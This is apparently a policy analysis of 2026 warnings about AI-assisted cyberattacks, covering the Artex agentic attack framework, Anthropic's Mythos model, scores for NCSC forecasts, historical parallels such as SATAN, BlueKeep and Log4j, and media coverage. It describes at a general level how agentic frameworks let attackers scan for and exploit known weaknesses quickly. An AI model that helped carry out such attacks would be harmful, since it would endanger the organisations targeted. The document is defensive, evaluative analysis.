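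AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. If 100 criminal groups each attack ten firms a month, and 20 of them switch to Artex without attacking more firms, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 200 a month but the total stays at 1,000. Some of the autumn rise was probably additional, because the main attraction of these frameworks is that they let a small group attack many targets at once. The blog post doesn't separate additional attacks from those that would have happened without AI.

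Timing explains some of the difference. The review's incident figures cover the year to 31 August, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), so they end just before the period in which the NCSC saw the rise. But Martin reported the experts' observation two months into that period, when it was presumably still current. Investigations take time, so the agency may not yet have recognised the pattern.

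Other governments soon described the same thing. On 1 December CISA disclosed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Otto (2026) noted in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now moved faster. These ordinary advisories came less than eight months after Singapore's precautionary one.

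### Comparing the attacks with the warnings

On 22 June the Five Eyes agencies warned that the timeline was months, and attackers were using Artex by August. A company director who read the statement as predicting serious attacks within months was roughly right. The 3 November report now looks like weaker evidence against that reading than it did at the time.

The agencies were less accurate about the cause. They had written about frontier models that would exceed the industry's expectations, but most of the Artex users whose installations analysts examined had chosen cheaper models. The NCSC attributed the change to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to a model's API, the channel through which other software sends it requests. Some of that access could be to frontier models, so they may have played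 a part. But a criminal with Artex and a cheap open model could have done much of this even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

ASD came closest to describing what happened. It had warned in its spring update that cheap open-weight models were catching up, and in August that the surrounding software mattered as much as the model. Its one poor guess was that most individuals lacked the computing power to run such models, which made organised groups with money the more immediate concern. An attacker who rents a model online or steals someone else's login does not need a powerful computer.

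These attacks don't support Singapore's claim that AI could cut the work of finding a flaw and building an exploit from months to hours. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". An attacker who finds an unchanged default password doesn't need to discover a new flaw or build an exploit. AI was finding serious new flaws by then, however. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports that governments and companies rushed to install updates in late October after AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Those flaws were found and then fixed, so they are evidence of AI's capability rather than of observed misuse.

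The autumn attacks do strengthen the case for one of Singapore's more expensive requests. CSA had asked organisations to deal with stolen credentials within minutes, citing AI-powered attacks, though it had no indication of any at the time. If an intruder can reach privileged access in under three hours, and an agent can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, a firm that checks its alerts the next morning is too late. The attacks also support CSA's suggestion to watch for intrusions that move faster than a person could, which was vague in April but by November was a fair description of how to spot Artex.

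Canada's agency had asked operators of critical infrastructure to plan for AI-driven attacks that bypass preventive controls. In November, the NCSC described no such attacks. It wrote that good basic practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks generate so much traffic that defenders can detect them fairly easily. The FBI agreed about the traffic but was less reassured, because the attackers may finish before anyone has organised a response. The NCSC added that future frameworks might generate less traffic.

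The NCSC and the FBI both wrote that AI had made attackers more capable. The NCSC called the frameworks "an uplift in capability", and the FBI wrote that people with minimal expertise could now run complex operations against several targets at once. In the same post, the NCSC wrote that the tools gave "no new capability" that a typical attacker lacked, but it was referring to the individual security tools that the agent operates, which have been around for years. The frameworks mostly save experienced criminals time, but they let beginners do things that used to require that experience.

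More attempts also raise the victim's risk, even if each one is unoriginal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting into a particular firm, ten independent attempts a year give about a 10% chance of a break-in, and a hundred give about 63%. If the firm has closed the known weaknesses, the chance per attempt may be close to zero, and the extra attempts add little risk. This is the best argument for the basic measures that every agency recommended in the spring, though it supports removing exposed systems and protecting logins as much as the daily patching that ASD put forward.

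Ireland's NCSC had concluded in April that defenders had the advantage for the time being. The UK agency said in its annual review that defenders would have the advantage in the long run, because they own the systems and can change them. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, since autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

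### How the NCSC's forecasts have done

Of these agencies, only the NCSC has made dated forecasts with probabilities over several years, so its record is the only one anyone can begin to score. Its January 2024 forecast covered the next two years, and its May 2025 forecast ran to 2027. Tech Monitor summarised one of the 2025 judgements, on how fast attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws. The forecasts to 2028 come from the 2026 annual review, including its chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and from an earlier lecture by Richard Horne that RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes.

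| Made | Forecast | Probability phrase | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certainly | Cannot be judged: no count isolates AI's share |
| January 2024 | AI makes studying targets and deceiving people more effective, more efficient and harder to detect | Almost certainly | Partly borne out: Google saw gains in productivity, but "harder to detect" is unproven |
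| January 2024 | More sophisticated uses stay restricted to well-equipped attackers | Highly likely | Cannot be judged for the two years; out of date by August 2026 |
| May 2025 | AI makes intrusions more efficient, and attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | On course, though agencies give no totals |
| May 2025 | The time from disclosure to exploitation shortens further | "Expected", in Tech Monitor's summary | Cannot be judged from the autumn attacks |
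| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | None confirmed so far |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 | Realistic possibility | Cannot be judged |
| 2026 lecture | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | Close to met |
| November 2026 | AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity | Highly likely | Under way, by the NCSC's own account |
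| November 2026 | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Cannot be judged yet |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Cannot be judged yet |

None of the forecasts has clearly failed, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the NCSC gave its highest probabilities to its broadest claims. Attacks were already increasing in 2024 and AI was already in use, so it would be hard for anyone to show by 2026 that AI had not increased attacks. Later in 2024, the NCSC described criminals' use of AI in almost the same words as its forecast, but restating a forecast is not the same as measuring whether it came true.

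The agency also lowered the likelihood it gave for much the same event. In January 2024 it said an increase in the volume and impact of attacks was "almost certain". ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that by May 2025 the phrase was "highly likely" for the period to 2027. That is one step lower on the yardstick. Without a count of AI-assisted attacks, nobody can tell which phrase was more accurate.

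The forecast that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" is more informative, because it could easily have been wrong. AISI's range tests show that the best models can now carry out a complete intrusion in a simulated network. In real attacks, however, the FBI found in December that people still picked the targets and supervised the runs. The Artex attacks reported so far also relied on ordinary weaknesses, so it is hard to call them "advanced". The forecast period has at least another year to run if "to 2027" includes 2027.

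The forecast in Horne's lecture nearly came true within months. The NCSC's November post describes attackers exploiting long-standing weaknesses at scale, and the FBI lists old, neglected services among the systems that Artex is good at finding. It is still unclear how much of this involved legacy technology and how much involved badly configured modern systems.

Of the forecasts to 2028, the one about ransomware will be the easiest to score because it specifies a type of attack and a country, but "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Burrows reported the forecast as "likely" instead of "highly likely", and the headline of her article left out the probability, so readers may score a forecast that the NCSC didn't make.

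Horne also warned on 3 November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't on the yardstick, but the warning can be checked against the NCSC's yearly figures. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. If next year's figures use the same definitions and are no higher, he was wrong about the number of incidents, though better defences might be part of the reason.

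### What the incident data can't settle

Victims can see what an attacker does to their systems, but rarely which software the attacker used. Artex is an exception because it is noisy and sometimes leaves its name in the records. Investigators are therefore good at recognising Artex, but perhaps much worse at recognising a careful attacker with a private framework. A rise in recognised cases could also partly reflect better recognition. Nobody could look for Artex in June because it hadn't been released, but by mid-November every security team had an FBI alert explaining what traces to search for.

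Investigators commonly describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic pointed out that the catalogue doesn't yet cover an AI agent that directs a whole attack and changes course by itself. An analyst who recorded only the techniques used in the November 2025 campaign would have missed the AI agent's role, which made the campaign unusual.

Much of the evidence comes from companies, each of which sees only some of the activity. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude but not how they use a DeepSeek model on their own computers, so developers' reports probably understate the use of open-weight models. Security companies see their customers' networks, and they sell protection against the threats they report. Their findings may well be accurate, and the agreement between Microsoft, Amazon and several governments makes it hard to doubt that the attacks were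 real, but it doesn't establish how many there were.

Governments have been reluctant to supply that number. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI's December notice gave no count, but Switzerland's cyber security centre said it had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. The European Commission waited four weeks to disclose its incident, and Regnier argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That's a reasonable motive during an investigation, but it leaves outsiders to work from the cases that leak.

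Early accounts can also change significantly. The FBI's alert of 13 November said the ConnectWise compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of the customers' systems. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the alert six days later, and in that version the same sentence refers to "attempted sign-ins". An attempted sign-in may fail, so an article based on the first version could have overstated the number of break-ins by thousands.

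The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" between January and May 2026, with no breakdown by use of AI. Those 200 are hard to reconcile with the 337 cases of all kinds that needed support over a full year, which suggests that the two figures use different definitions. The NCSC also reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted incidents since September but gave no starting or end figure, so they could have gone from two a month to ten, or from forty to two hundred.

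## Earlier warnings issued before attacks were seen

Thirty-one years before Artex, the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced a free program that would automatically search networks for weak systems. Response teams in the US and Australia warned about it before its release, and before anyone had used it in an attack. The outcomes of that warning and several later ones are now known, but those of most of the 2026 advisories are not yet known.

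### SATAN

The program, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), was due for release on 5 April 1995. A user gave it the address of one computer or a group of them and chose how thorough the scan should be. SATAN worked out which services each machine offered, checked for well-known weaknesses and listed them in a web browser, with advice on how to fix them. It only reported what it found and did not break in. *An overview of SATAN* (1995), from Australia's response team AUSCERT, lists eleven weaknesses that the program looked for, all of which intruders had already used.

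Some of the response teams had examined the tool itself, so they had better evidence than most agencies had about Mythos in April 2026. The CERT Coordination Center's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) was based on a test version and came out two days before the tool's release. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded with US defence funding after a worm spread across the internet in 1988. It wrote that the weaknesses SATAN detected were "not new", but that an easy, widely available way of finding them raised the threat to sites that had not dealt with them. It also expected that people might modify SATAN to break into systems. It told administrators to install the available patches and pointed them to free tools they could use before the release.

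The US Energy Department's response team had published its own notice on 29 March. In *A Look at SATAN*, Fisher (1995) wrote that the safety of any system depended on "who utilizes SATAN first". He thought some of the weaknesses had no satisfactory solution yet, while AUSCERT wrote that each had "a workaround or solution". Both may have been right, since switching off a faulty service is a workaround but not a satisfactory solution for someone who needs the service.

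Newspapers were much more alarmed. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page on Farmer's website, quotes the Oakland Tribune comparing the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Farmer presumably picked the quotations that later looked most mistaken, but other reports confirm the mood. Silicon Graphics, the computer maker that employed him, came under pressure to discipline him and fired him shortly before the release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications*. Farmer told The Independent that he believed "most people will do right". AUSCERT said it was publishing its advisory partly to "dispel some of the confusion".

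It is hard to tell how many administrators followed the advice. The best clue comes from December 1996, when Farmer used SATAN to survey popular websites. He found nearly a third of them highly vulnerable, according to *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, and Venema thought the results were probably conservative. Many sites were evidently still exposed after twenty months of warnings and free scanning, though without an earlier survey nobody can say whether security had improved.

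The predicted wave of break-ins does not appear in the records. The CERT Coordination Center counted 1,334 incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, the year SATAN was released. Annual growth fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reconstructed the incidents from the center's records and found a slight fall between 1994 and 1995. Scanning tools of any kind appeared in 2.6% of the incidents he studied from 1989 to 1995.

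These figures rule out a dramatic surge in reported incidents, but not a rise in probing. The center also attributed the slower growth to newer response teams taking some of the reports, sites handling repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports were part of one large incident. Howard also cited two US military studies, one estimating that about one in 140 attacks was reported and the other about one in eight. An administrator whose system had been scanned but not broken into would probably have been even less likely to notice or report it.

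The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995), published on 26 July, listed as its first item a surge in "IP spoofing", in which an intruder forges the address that a message comes from.

The response teams' warnings were more accurate than the newspapers'. AUSCERT had forecast more probing, both intentional and accidental, and the CERT Coordination Center had limited its warning to sites that had not fixed known problems. In June 1996 Pethia, who managed the center, told a US Senate subcommittee that automated tools let even "technically naive" would-be intruders scan the internet for weaknesses. His testimony fits AUSCERT's forecast, although he gave no number and did not single out SATAN. Fisher's statement that SATAN was "guaranteed to have a large impact" on internet security looks too strong, at least if he meant harm.

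The advice also had a small, unforeseen drawback. The response teams had encouraged administrators to consider running SATAN on their own networks, but its first release contained a vulnerability. On 11 April, the CERT Coordination Center (1995) revised its advisory to point readers to a separate notice about the vulnerability and added five precautions for anyone running the program.

Time's *The Devil in the Network*, published the week after the release, called SATAN the "most dreaded computer program since the Michelangelo virus" but already suggested that it might end up closing security holes. In May, Sun Microsystems hired Farmer to develop security programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1995).

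### AutoSploit

The same argument came up again in early 2018, when a "cyber security enthusiast" released AutoSploit. The program combined Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. It could both pick targets and attack them, whereas SATAN had left the attack to the user.

This time the dispute was mainly among security professionals. Help Net Security's *AutoSploit* (2018) quoted Craig Williams, who considered the tool close to malware because it seemed designed to attack systems its user did not control. Chris Morales told SecurityWeek that it made life "infinitely easier" for unskilled attackers. Richard Bejtlich saw "no need to release this", and Durusau quoted this complaint to mock it.

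The best reply was that AutoSploit added little. *'AutoSploit' Tool Makes Unskilled Hacking Easier Than Ever*, reposted by l33tdawg (2018), estimated that people could already build the same thing in an hour or two by combining copied scripts. No well-known attack has been blamed on AutoSploit, but this is weak evidence that nobody used it, because a victim would have seen only an ordinary Metasploit exploit, not the program that chose it.

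### BlueKeep

On 14 May 2019 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the feature for controlling a Windows computer remotely. The flaw, which researchers nicknamed BlueKeep, affected older versions of Windows and let an attacker run programs on a machine without logging in. Microsoft called it "wormable", meaning that malicious software could use it to spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything. The UK's NCSC had found and reported the flaw. No attacks were known, but a patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes.

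Three weeks later the NSA issued its own warning, *Patch Remote Desktop Services on Legacy Versions of Windows* (2019), and gave the "devastating computer worms" of the past as its reason. One of these, WannaCry, had disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The NSA also predicted that it was "likely only a matter of time" before attackers could easily get code that exploited the flaw, as quoted in Redmondmag's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Advisory on 'BlueKeep' Windows RDS Flaw* (2019). CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote the same day in *NSA Releases Advisory on BlueKeep Vulnerability* (2019) that "potentially millions of machines" remained unpatched. Morris (2019), in *‘Devastating Computer Worms’*, attributed the NSA's involvement to the number of people who ignore Microsoft's own requests to update.

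Because BlueKeep was a single flaw, researchers could count the machines that still had it. The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet in late May and found about 950,000. BitSight, a company that rates organisations' security, found about 970,000 at the end of May and 805,000 on 2 July, a fall of 17% in the month of the NSA's warning. In November 2020 Jan Kopriva of the SANS Internet Storm Center still found more than 245,000. If the number had kept falling by 17% a month, only about 40,000 would have been left, so the clean-up must have slowed considerably. Some of the later fall was unrelated to the warnings, because Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 7 in January 2020 and many owners replaced it.

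The NSA's forecast came true in about three months, when the developers of Metasploit published an exploit in September. The first widespread attacks came to light at the start of November, after decoy computers run by the researcher Kevin Beaumont began to crash. The attackers were trying to install software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Their code did not spread by itself, and it often crashed the machine instead of taking it over. Later that month, *Remote Desktop Protocol Exploitation* (2019), from the US health sector's cyber security centre (HC3), still listed BlueKeep among the major exploits that hospitals should know about.

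A large BlueKeep worm never appeared. The preparedness paradox, in which a warning leads people to patch and so prevents the attack, can explain only part of this. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, and in July 2019 about four times that many were still vulnerable to BlueKeep on the open internet alone. The exploit's tendency to crash its targets probably mattered, and so did the attackers' aims. A criminal who wants to use other people's computers quietly for months has little reason to release a worm that every security team would notice.

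### Shields Up

The UK's NCSC published guidance for a period of heightened cyber threat on 28 January 2022, as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border. CISA began its "Shields Up" campaign in February. Both agencies said they knew of no specific threat to their own country. They were worried because Russia had a record of attacking Ukrainian networks, and one such attack, NotPetya in 2017, had spread to companies around the world. Their evidence was therefore about a known attacker's intentions, whereas in April 2026 agencies knew of a new capability but had very little evidence of who would use it.

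The agencies asked organisations to take familiar steps, such as patching, checking backups and reviewing who had access to what. It is hard to say how much of this organisations did. In July 2022 Paul Maddinson, an NCSC director, said "many have done so", according to Professional Security, but he gave no figure.

The most serious known spillover came on 24 February, about an hour before the invasion, when an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off internet users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Operators also lost remote contact with thousands of German wind turbines. The UK, the US and the EU later blamed Russia. No comparable attack on British or American infrastructure became known in the following months.

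By summer the NCSC had begun to worry about the people carrying out its advice. NCSC's *Preparing for the long haul* (2022), a blog post of 5 July, notes that the pandemic, ransomware and Log4j had already strained security teams before the war began. The agency warned that long periods of intense pressure could lead to burnout, and with it "unsafe behaviours and errors", which means a prolonged alert can make an organisation less secure.

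The agency's new guidance, which Business Wales summarised, divided such an alert into two phases. In the first, acute phase, an organisation strengthens its defences and deals with its vulnerabilities. In the second, which may last much longer, it tries to maintain those defences without exhausting its staff. The NCSC gave no all-clear and thought the threat might diminish but was "unlikely to return to the previous baseline", so it recommended permanent improvements that would not need people to work around the clock. Similarly, in November 2023 CISA launched "Shields Ready", a campaign about long-term preparation, alongside its original one.

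This was sensible advice, but it gave firms no way to decide when to stop the temporary measures. Suppose extra night shifts cost a firm £30,000 a month and would prevent £1 million of damage if an attack came. They are worth paying for while the chance of an attack is above 3% a month. If the chance is 5% in March and 1% in August, the firm should cancel the shifts at some point in between, but it cannot work out when if it knows only that the threat remains higher than it used to be.

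No one can check whether the original warning was accurate either, because the agencies named no event, date or probability. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly (2022) that Ukraine had survived a significant onslaught partly because Ukrainians "knew what to expect and they were prepared for it". That may well be true of Ukraine, which had years of practice against the same attacker, but it doesn't show that the guidance stopped any attacks in Britain, which faced no such onslaught.

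### Log4j

Log4j is a free component that programmers use to record what their software does. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it that let attackers take control of a wide range of systems over the internet. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the first obvious signs of this appeared in Minecraft, an online game. Officials issued urgent warnings, but only after attacks had been seen, as with ordinary advisories. On 17 December CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies.

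Responding to the Log4j vulnerability took a great deal of work. Lanterman (2022) reports that one person told the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode, that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". The work was difficult partly because Log4j was built into other companies' products. Firms often didn't know whether they had it, and those that found it might have to wait for several suppliers to update their software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, equivalent to more than sixteen people working full time for a year at 2,000 hours each.

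In its July 2022 report, the board found that, "somewhat surprisingly", attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted. It admitted that this conclusion had been difficult to reach because, as quoted by HSToday, "no authoritative source exists to understand exploitation trends", many organisations did not collect the information, and reporting was still largely voluntary.

Some accounts left out this caution. CBS News reported that the flaw "did not compromise critical infrastructure", whereas the board had said only that it was not aware of any significant attack on such systems. Verdict reported that an executive at a security vendor found it hard to believe that a flaw in such a widely used component had done no real damage to critical infrastructure. His argument assumes that a severe flaw must have caused severe harm, which is the point in question, but the board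 had too little data to prove him wrong.

The board considered the event ongoing. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would probably remain in systems for years or even decades, so its finding covered only the first seven months.

### What carries over to AI

| Case | Evidence when agencies warned | What recipients could fix | Evidence that they acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
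| SATAN, 1995 | Examination of a test version | Eleven known weaknesses | Many websites still weak in 1996 | No surge in reported incidents |
| BlueKeep, 2019 | A confirmed flaw, no known attacks | One flaw, with one patch | Exposed machines fell 17% in a month, more later | Limited attacks, no large worm |
| Shields Up and the NCSC's guidance, 2022 | A known attacker's record and an approaching war | General weaknesses | "Many" organisations, no figures | Spillover in Europe, no comparable attack known in the US or UK |
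| Log4j, 2021 | Attacks under way | One flaw, spread across many products | 33,000 hours at one department | Less exploitation than many experts predicted |

Log4j is the most useful of these cases for judging early warnings in general. Experts overestimated the harm even though they could watch the attacks happening, so an agency that waits for the first victim can still misjudge the harm. Observed misuse shows that attackers can and will use a flaw, but not how many will, or whether they will find it more profitable than what they were doing before.

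The NSA correctly predicted that exploit code for BlueKeep would become available. The worm that agencies feared was a separate event, which depended on somebody making the exploit reliable and choosing to let it spread. An agency writing about AI could improve its forecasts by predicting separately when attackers will obtain a capability, when they will first use it and when it will cause widespread harm.

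SATAN looks like the closest parallel to Artex. Both were free tools offered for defence, were noisy enough for defenders to detect, and targeted weaknesses that were already widely known. The CERT Coordination Center's sentence about vulnerabilities that were "not new" could have appeared almost unchanged in the NCSC's post of November 2026. But the mild outcome in 1995 is not very reassuring, because SATAN gave its user a list of weak machines, and the user still needed the skill and patience to break into them one at a time. AutoSploit automated that step with a fixed set of exploits. Artex can adapt its attack as it goes, so it replaces much of the skilled labour that probably limited the damage from SATAN.

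The internet was also less dangerous in 1995. Howard estimated that a typical site was involved in at most about one incident a year. There was no ransomware industry looking for easier ways to break in, and SATAN ran only on certain Unix systems with more memory than most home computers had.

The main difference between BlueKeep and frontier AI is that BlueKeep had a patch. Installing it fixed the problem, and researchers could scan the internet to see how many firms had not done so. No update removes AI's general ability to find and exploit flaws. If a firm fixes every weakness that today's models can find, next year's model may find others. Agencies also have no single number to track, although they could count parts of the problem, such as how many organisations leave a serious flaw unpatched for more than a week.

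In this respect the 2026 advisories resemble Shields Up more than BlueKeep. ASD asked businesses to consider patching every day but gave no end date. A firm that automates its updates can keep this up indefinitely, but one that relies on administrators working late will run into the trouble the NCSC described in July 2022. The agencies could have used the NCSC's distinction between an acute phase and a protracted one, and told firms which measures belonged to each.

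The comparison with Log4j also has limits. Log4j was hard to remove because it was built into so many products, and AI may help with that kind of problem by searching code faster than people can. SATAN, as Fisher noted, could also help both attackers and defenders, but everyone received it on the same day, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first. Of the four earlier cases, perhaps only BlueKeep tests whether such a head start works, because Microsoft was able to work on the flaw privately until the patch was ready.

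### Famous cases are a poor sample

People remember SATAN because newspapers compared it to rifles and then nothing much happened. They have mostly forgotten the rest of the CERT Coordination Center's work. Pethia told the Senate that the center had issued 119 advisories by June 1996, and his list includes eighteen numbered advisories from 1995, on subjects such as a flaw in the encryption of remote logins. Some of those warnings may have prevented serious harm and others may have wasted people's time, but neither outcome attracts much attention.

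The lesson drawn from past warnings can also depend on which cases are chosen. SATAN, BlueKeep and Log4j all turned out milder than many people had feared, and someone who knew only these three might conclude that cyber warnings are usually exaggerated. In March 2017, two months before the WannaCry worm spread, Microsoft released the relevant patch, but a great many organisations had not installed it when the worm arrived. Someone who started from WannaCry would instead conclude that the danger lies in ignoring warnings. The NSA drew roughly that conclusion when it wrote about BlueKeep.

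Even an unbiased sample of four warnings would show very little about how often such warnings are followed by a disaster. If half of them were, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) that none of four randomly chosen warnings was. To measure the success rate, a researcher would have to take every advisory from a given year and find out what happened to each flaw afterwards. The researcher would also have to look for attacks that no agency had warned about, since these don't appear in a list of warnings. The necessary records may not exist for older advisories, and the Cyber Safety Review Board had trouble finding them for Log4j after only seven months.

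## How the 2026 warnings were received and what followed from them

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a three-page joint statement on 22 June 2026, but more people probably read the news coverage than the statement itself. It gave a timeline of months without specifying what would happen in that time, so journalists had to decide that for themselves.

### The headlines and the text

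Reuters stayed close to the original warning. Satter, in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, wrote that AI was "poised to supercharge offensive hacking capabilities" and then quoted the agencies' forecast in full. The law firm Alston & Bird told its clients that the months in the forecast referred to the transformation of attack and defence, which is one natural reading. Davies (2026), in *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, took them to refer to the arrival of new models. The agencies' wording allows that too, although the article's phrase "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses" was Euronews's own.

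Other outlets reported things that the agencies had not written. The most alarming headline was Gizmodo's, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*. The closest passage in the statement begins "Breaches will occur" and explains that preparation helps stop them from becoming major crises. The agencies thought firms could avoid such crises, but the headline presented them as a forecast. The article itself is calmer and quotes the passage. Olivia Shen of USSC, an Australian research centre, summed up the passage better when she told CNN that breaches were a matter of when, not if.

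CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that models capable of causing havoc were "months away" from being publicly available, and The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* quoted the same phrase. The statement contains neither that phrase nor any forecast about public release. An official may have used the phrase elsewhere, but neither article identifies one. The forecast would also have been odd that week. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had already released a supposedly safer version of Mythos to the public, called Claude Fable 5, and had then switched it off for everyone after the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals.

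Scripps News wrote that models able to "overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses" were months away. USSC's page about Shen's interview opens with the same sentence, so both probably took it from CNN and are not independent readings of the statement. The agencies did not predict that defences would be overwhelmed. They wrote that success would come from "getting the basics right".

TechRadar's *'Act now'* said in its headline that models "specialized for cyber attacks" were on the way, but the agencies were writing about general models, which defenders also use. The mistake matters because a government could ban a model built only for attacking without much loss to anyone else.

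Computer Weekly's headline *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) understated the warning by implying that such attacks had not begun, whereas the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a careful summary published in July by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, told clients that advanced models were "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The agencies had not used that word, which has a fixed meaning on the UK's probability yardstick.

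The agencies are partly to blame for all this, because a headline needs an event and they had not named one.

### The view that the warning was overdue

Many specialists thought the statement came late. CyberScoop wrote that security and AI experts had been saying the same thing for a year. The case for this view is that attackers didn't have to wait for Mythos, because they could use older commercial models, open-source models or access bought on the black market. Open-source models had trailed those of the leading companies by only six to eight months. CyberScoop added that older Claude models and Chinese open-source models already had the capabilities that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The autumn's attacks fit this view well, since most seem to have involved cheap models.

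Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the statement "underscores" what his committee had repeatedly heard from industry leaders. He took it to mean that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier models, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure needed access to those models. He may be right about China, but the agencies did not mention it, so their statement supports his request for better defensive tools more than the reason he gave.

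The complaint that the warnings came late is more justified for their urgent tone than for their dates. The UK's NCSC published its first assessment of AI and cyber threats in January 2024, when the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. At that time, almost no test results would have supported a statement as urgent as the one the Five Eyes agencies issued in June 2026. But an agency could have written that statement two months earlier, in April, on much the same evidence.

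### The charge of hype

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make Mythos sound formidable. Gizmodo noted that the company had begun the process of going public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, also advertised Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was puzzled by the progress report in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He accepted that the model was finding a lot of vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous. But almost none had been patched, and he thought there was "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it. A commenter on his post relayed a blogger's harsher suspicion that sending maintainers a report without a ready-made patch looked like "pressure to pay for protection".

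The last charge is weak when applied to volunteers, since Anthropic was also supporting open-source maintainers and had partnered with a foundation project that helps them sort through reports. Schneier's objection is harder to answer. By convention, a finder keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the supplier can fix it, and Anthropic could not publish its evidence without helping attackers. The secrecy was reasonable, but it gave outsiders no further grounds for believing the numbers.

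Anthropic has tried to address the problem with a public ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash, which won't match the published one if even a single word has changed. Outsiders can therefore check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten a finding since posting its hash, but they can't use the ledger to check whether the flaw is real or important.

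Anthropic relied mostly on six outside security firms to check Mythos's findings. By 22 May, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 November that the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2%. That figure is slightly inflated because it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had also engaged the firms, which may have biased their reviews, but they had little to gain from approving false findings that maintainers would then reject.

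VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked the ledger and found that some of its totals didn't match Anthropic's dashboard. These errors are embarrassing, but they don't suggest that the flaws were invented. Better evidence that the flaws exist comes from the dashboard's public records, which by November included flaws in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL.

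The claim that Mythos finds real flaws has held up, but the largest reported count is still the hardest to check. Anthropic wrote in May that it and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but the details of most remained confidential. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious, so citing only the total would overstate the danger fivefold.

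### The complaint that the advice was old

CyberScoop accepted that the models were powerful but said the official guidance was "largely the same as it has been for decades". The Next Web made the same point more sympathetically. The agencies had said so themselves, and Anthropic introduced its own recommendations in May with the words "The advice below is not new". ASIC, the regulator of Australia's financial markets and services, wrote that frontier models "do not change the fundamentals of good cyber resilience".

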